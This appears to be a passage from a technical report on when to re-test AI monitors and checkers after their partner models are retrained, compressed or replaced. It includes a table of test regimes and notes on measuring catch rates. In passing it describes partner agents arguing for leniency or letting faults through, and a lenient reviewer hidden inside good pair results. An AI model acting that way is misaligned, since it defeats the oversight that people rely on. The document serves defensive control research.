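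Running every test after every update can also lead to rushed, lower-quality tests. Anthropic (2026) writes in the history of its policy that it once finished its evaluations three days late because its teams were improving them. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushing them and lowering their quality. A quick check after each update and a full test after larger changes would be a sensible compromise.

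### What to test again

The evidence supports different tests for different changes:

| What changed | Component with its new partner | The pair working together |
|---|---|---|
| The component's own weights | Full test | Full test |
| The partner's weights, without training on the component's verdicts | Measure the new mix of faults and spot-check each kind | Short test |
| The partner's weights, with training on the component's verdicts or a shared reward | Full test with new faults of each kind | Full test |
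| The partner is compressed but otherwise the same | Spot check | Usually unnecessary |
| The partner is a different model | Full test | Full test |
| The component or partner keeps memories from earlier work | Test with those memories loaded | Test over many episodes |
| The rewards or feedback that agents see during use | Test under the new feedback | Test over many episodes |

If the component and its partner share weights, training either one changes both, so the first row applies. The compression row is based mainly on Duan's results for activation monitors, and other components might be more sensitive.

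Testing the component with its new partner shows whether it still catches faults or insists on evidence, while testing the pair shows whether faults still get through when the partner can reply, ask for leniency or let faults pass itself. GPT-6-Luna's newcomers show that the pair's results can get much worse while the component hardly changes. The reverse problem arose in the mixed PROVE pairs, where a good result for the pair concealed one lenient reviewer. When both tests are feasible, it's best to run both and report each agent's results separately.

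To measure the new mix of faults, the developer has to take a random sample of the retrained partner's work, including work that the component approved, and have someone or something other than the component check it for faults. Counting only the faults that the component flags would leave out the ones it misses. This can take a lot of work, because if 5% of programs are faulty, the developer has to review about 2,000 to find 100 faulty ones. Even with 100 faults of one kind, an estimated catch rate near 30% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

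Planting faults takes less work, but it covers only the mistakes the tester thinks the partner might make. It is a good way to check whether the component still catches 95% of crashes. It can't measure how often the retrained partner causes crashes, or detect whether the partner has started making a kind of mistake the tester hasn't thought of.

Waiting for faults to come to light is often too slow. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a bank may learn of a fraudulent transaction only from a later chargeback, and that a loan may default months after the bank approves it. A security hole that a checker missed may also stay hidden for months.

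A developer can look for changes in the partner's output in the meantime, such as longer reports or different tools. But *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns that detectors can miss subtle changes, so failing to detect a change doesn't prove that an old guarantee still holds. When a detector does find a material change, the paper's suggestions include collecting new test data, adding human review and suspending automatic updates. For a team with a frozen checker, the developer could also keep running the old version of the partner until the new one passes its tests.
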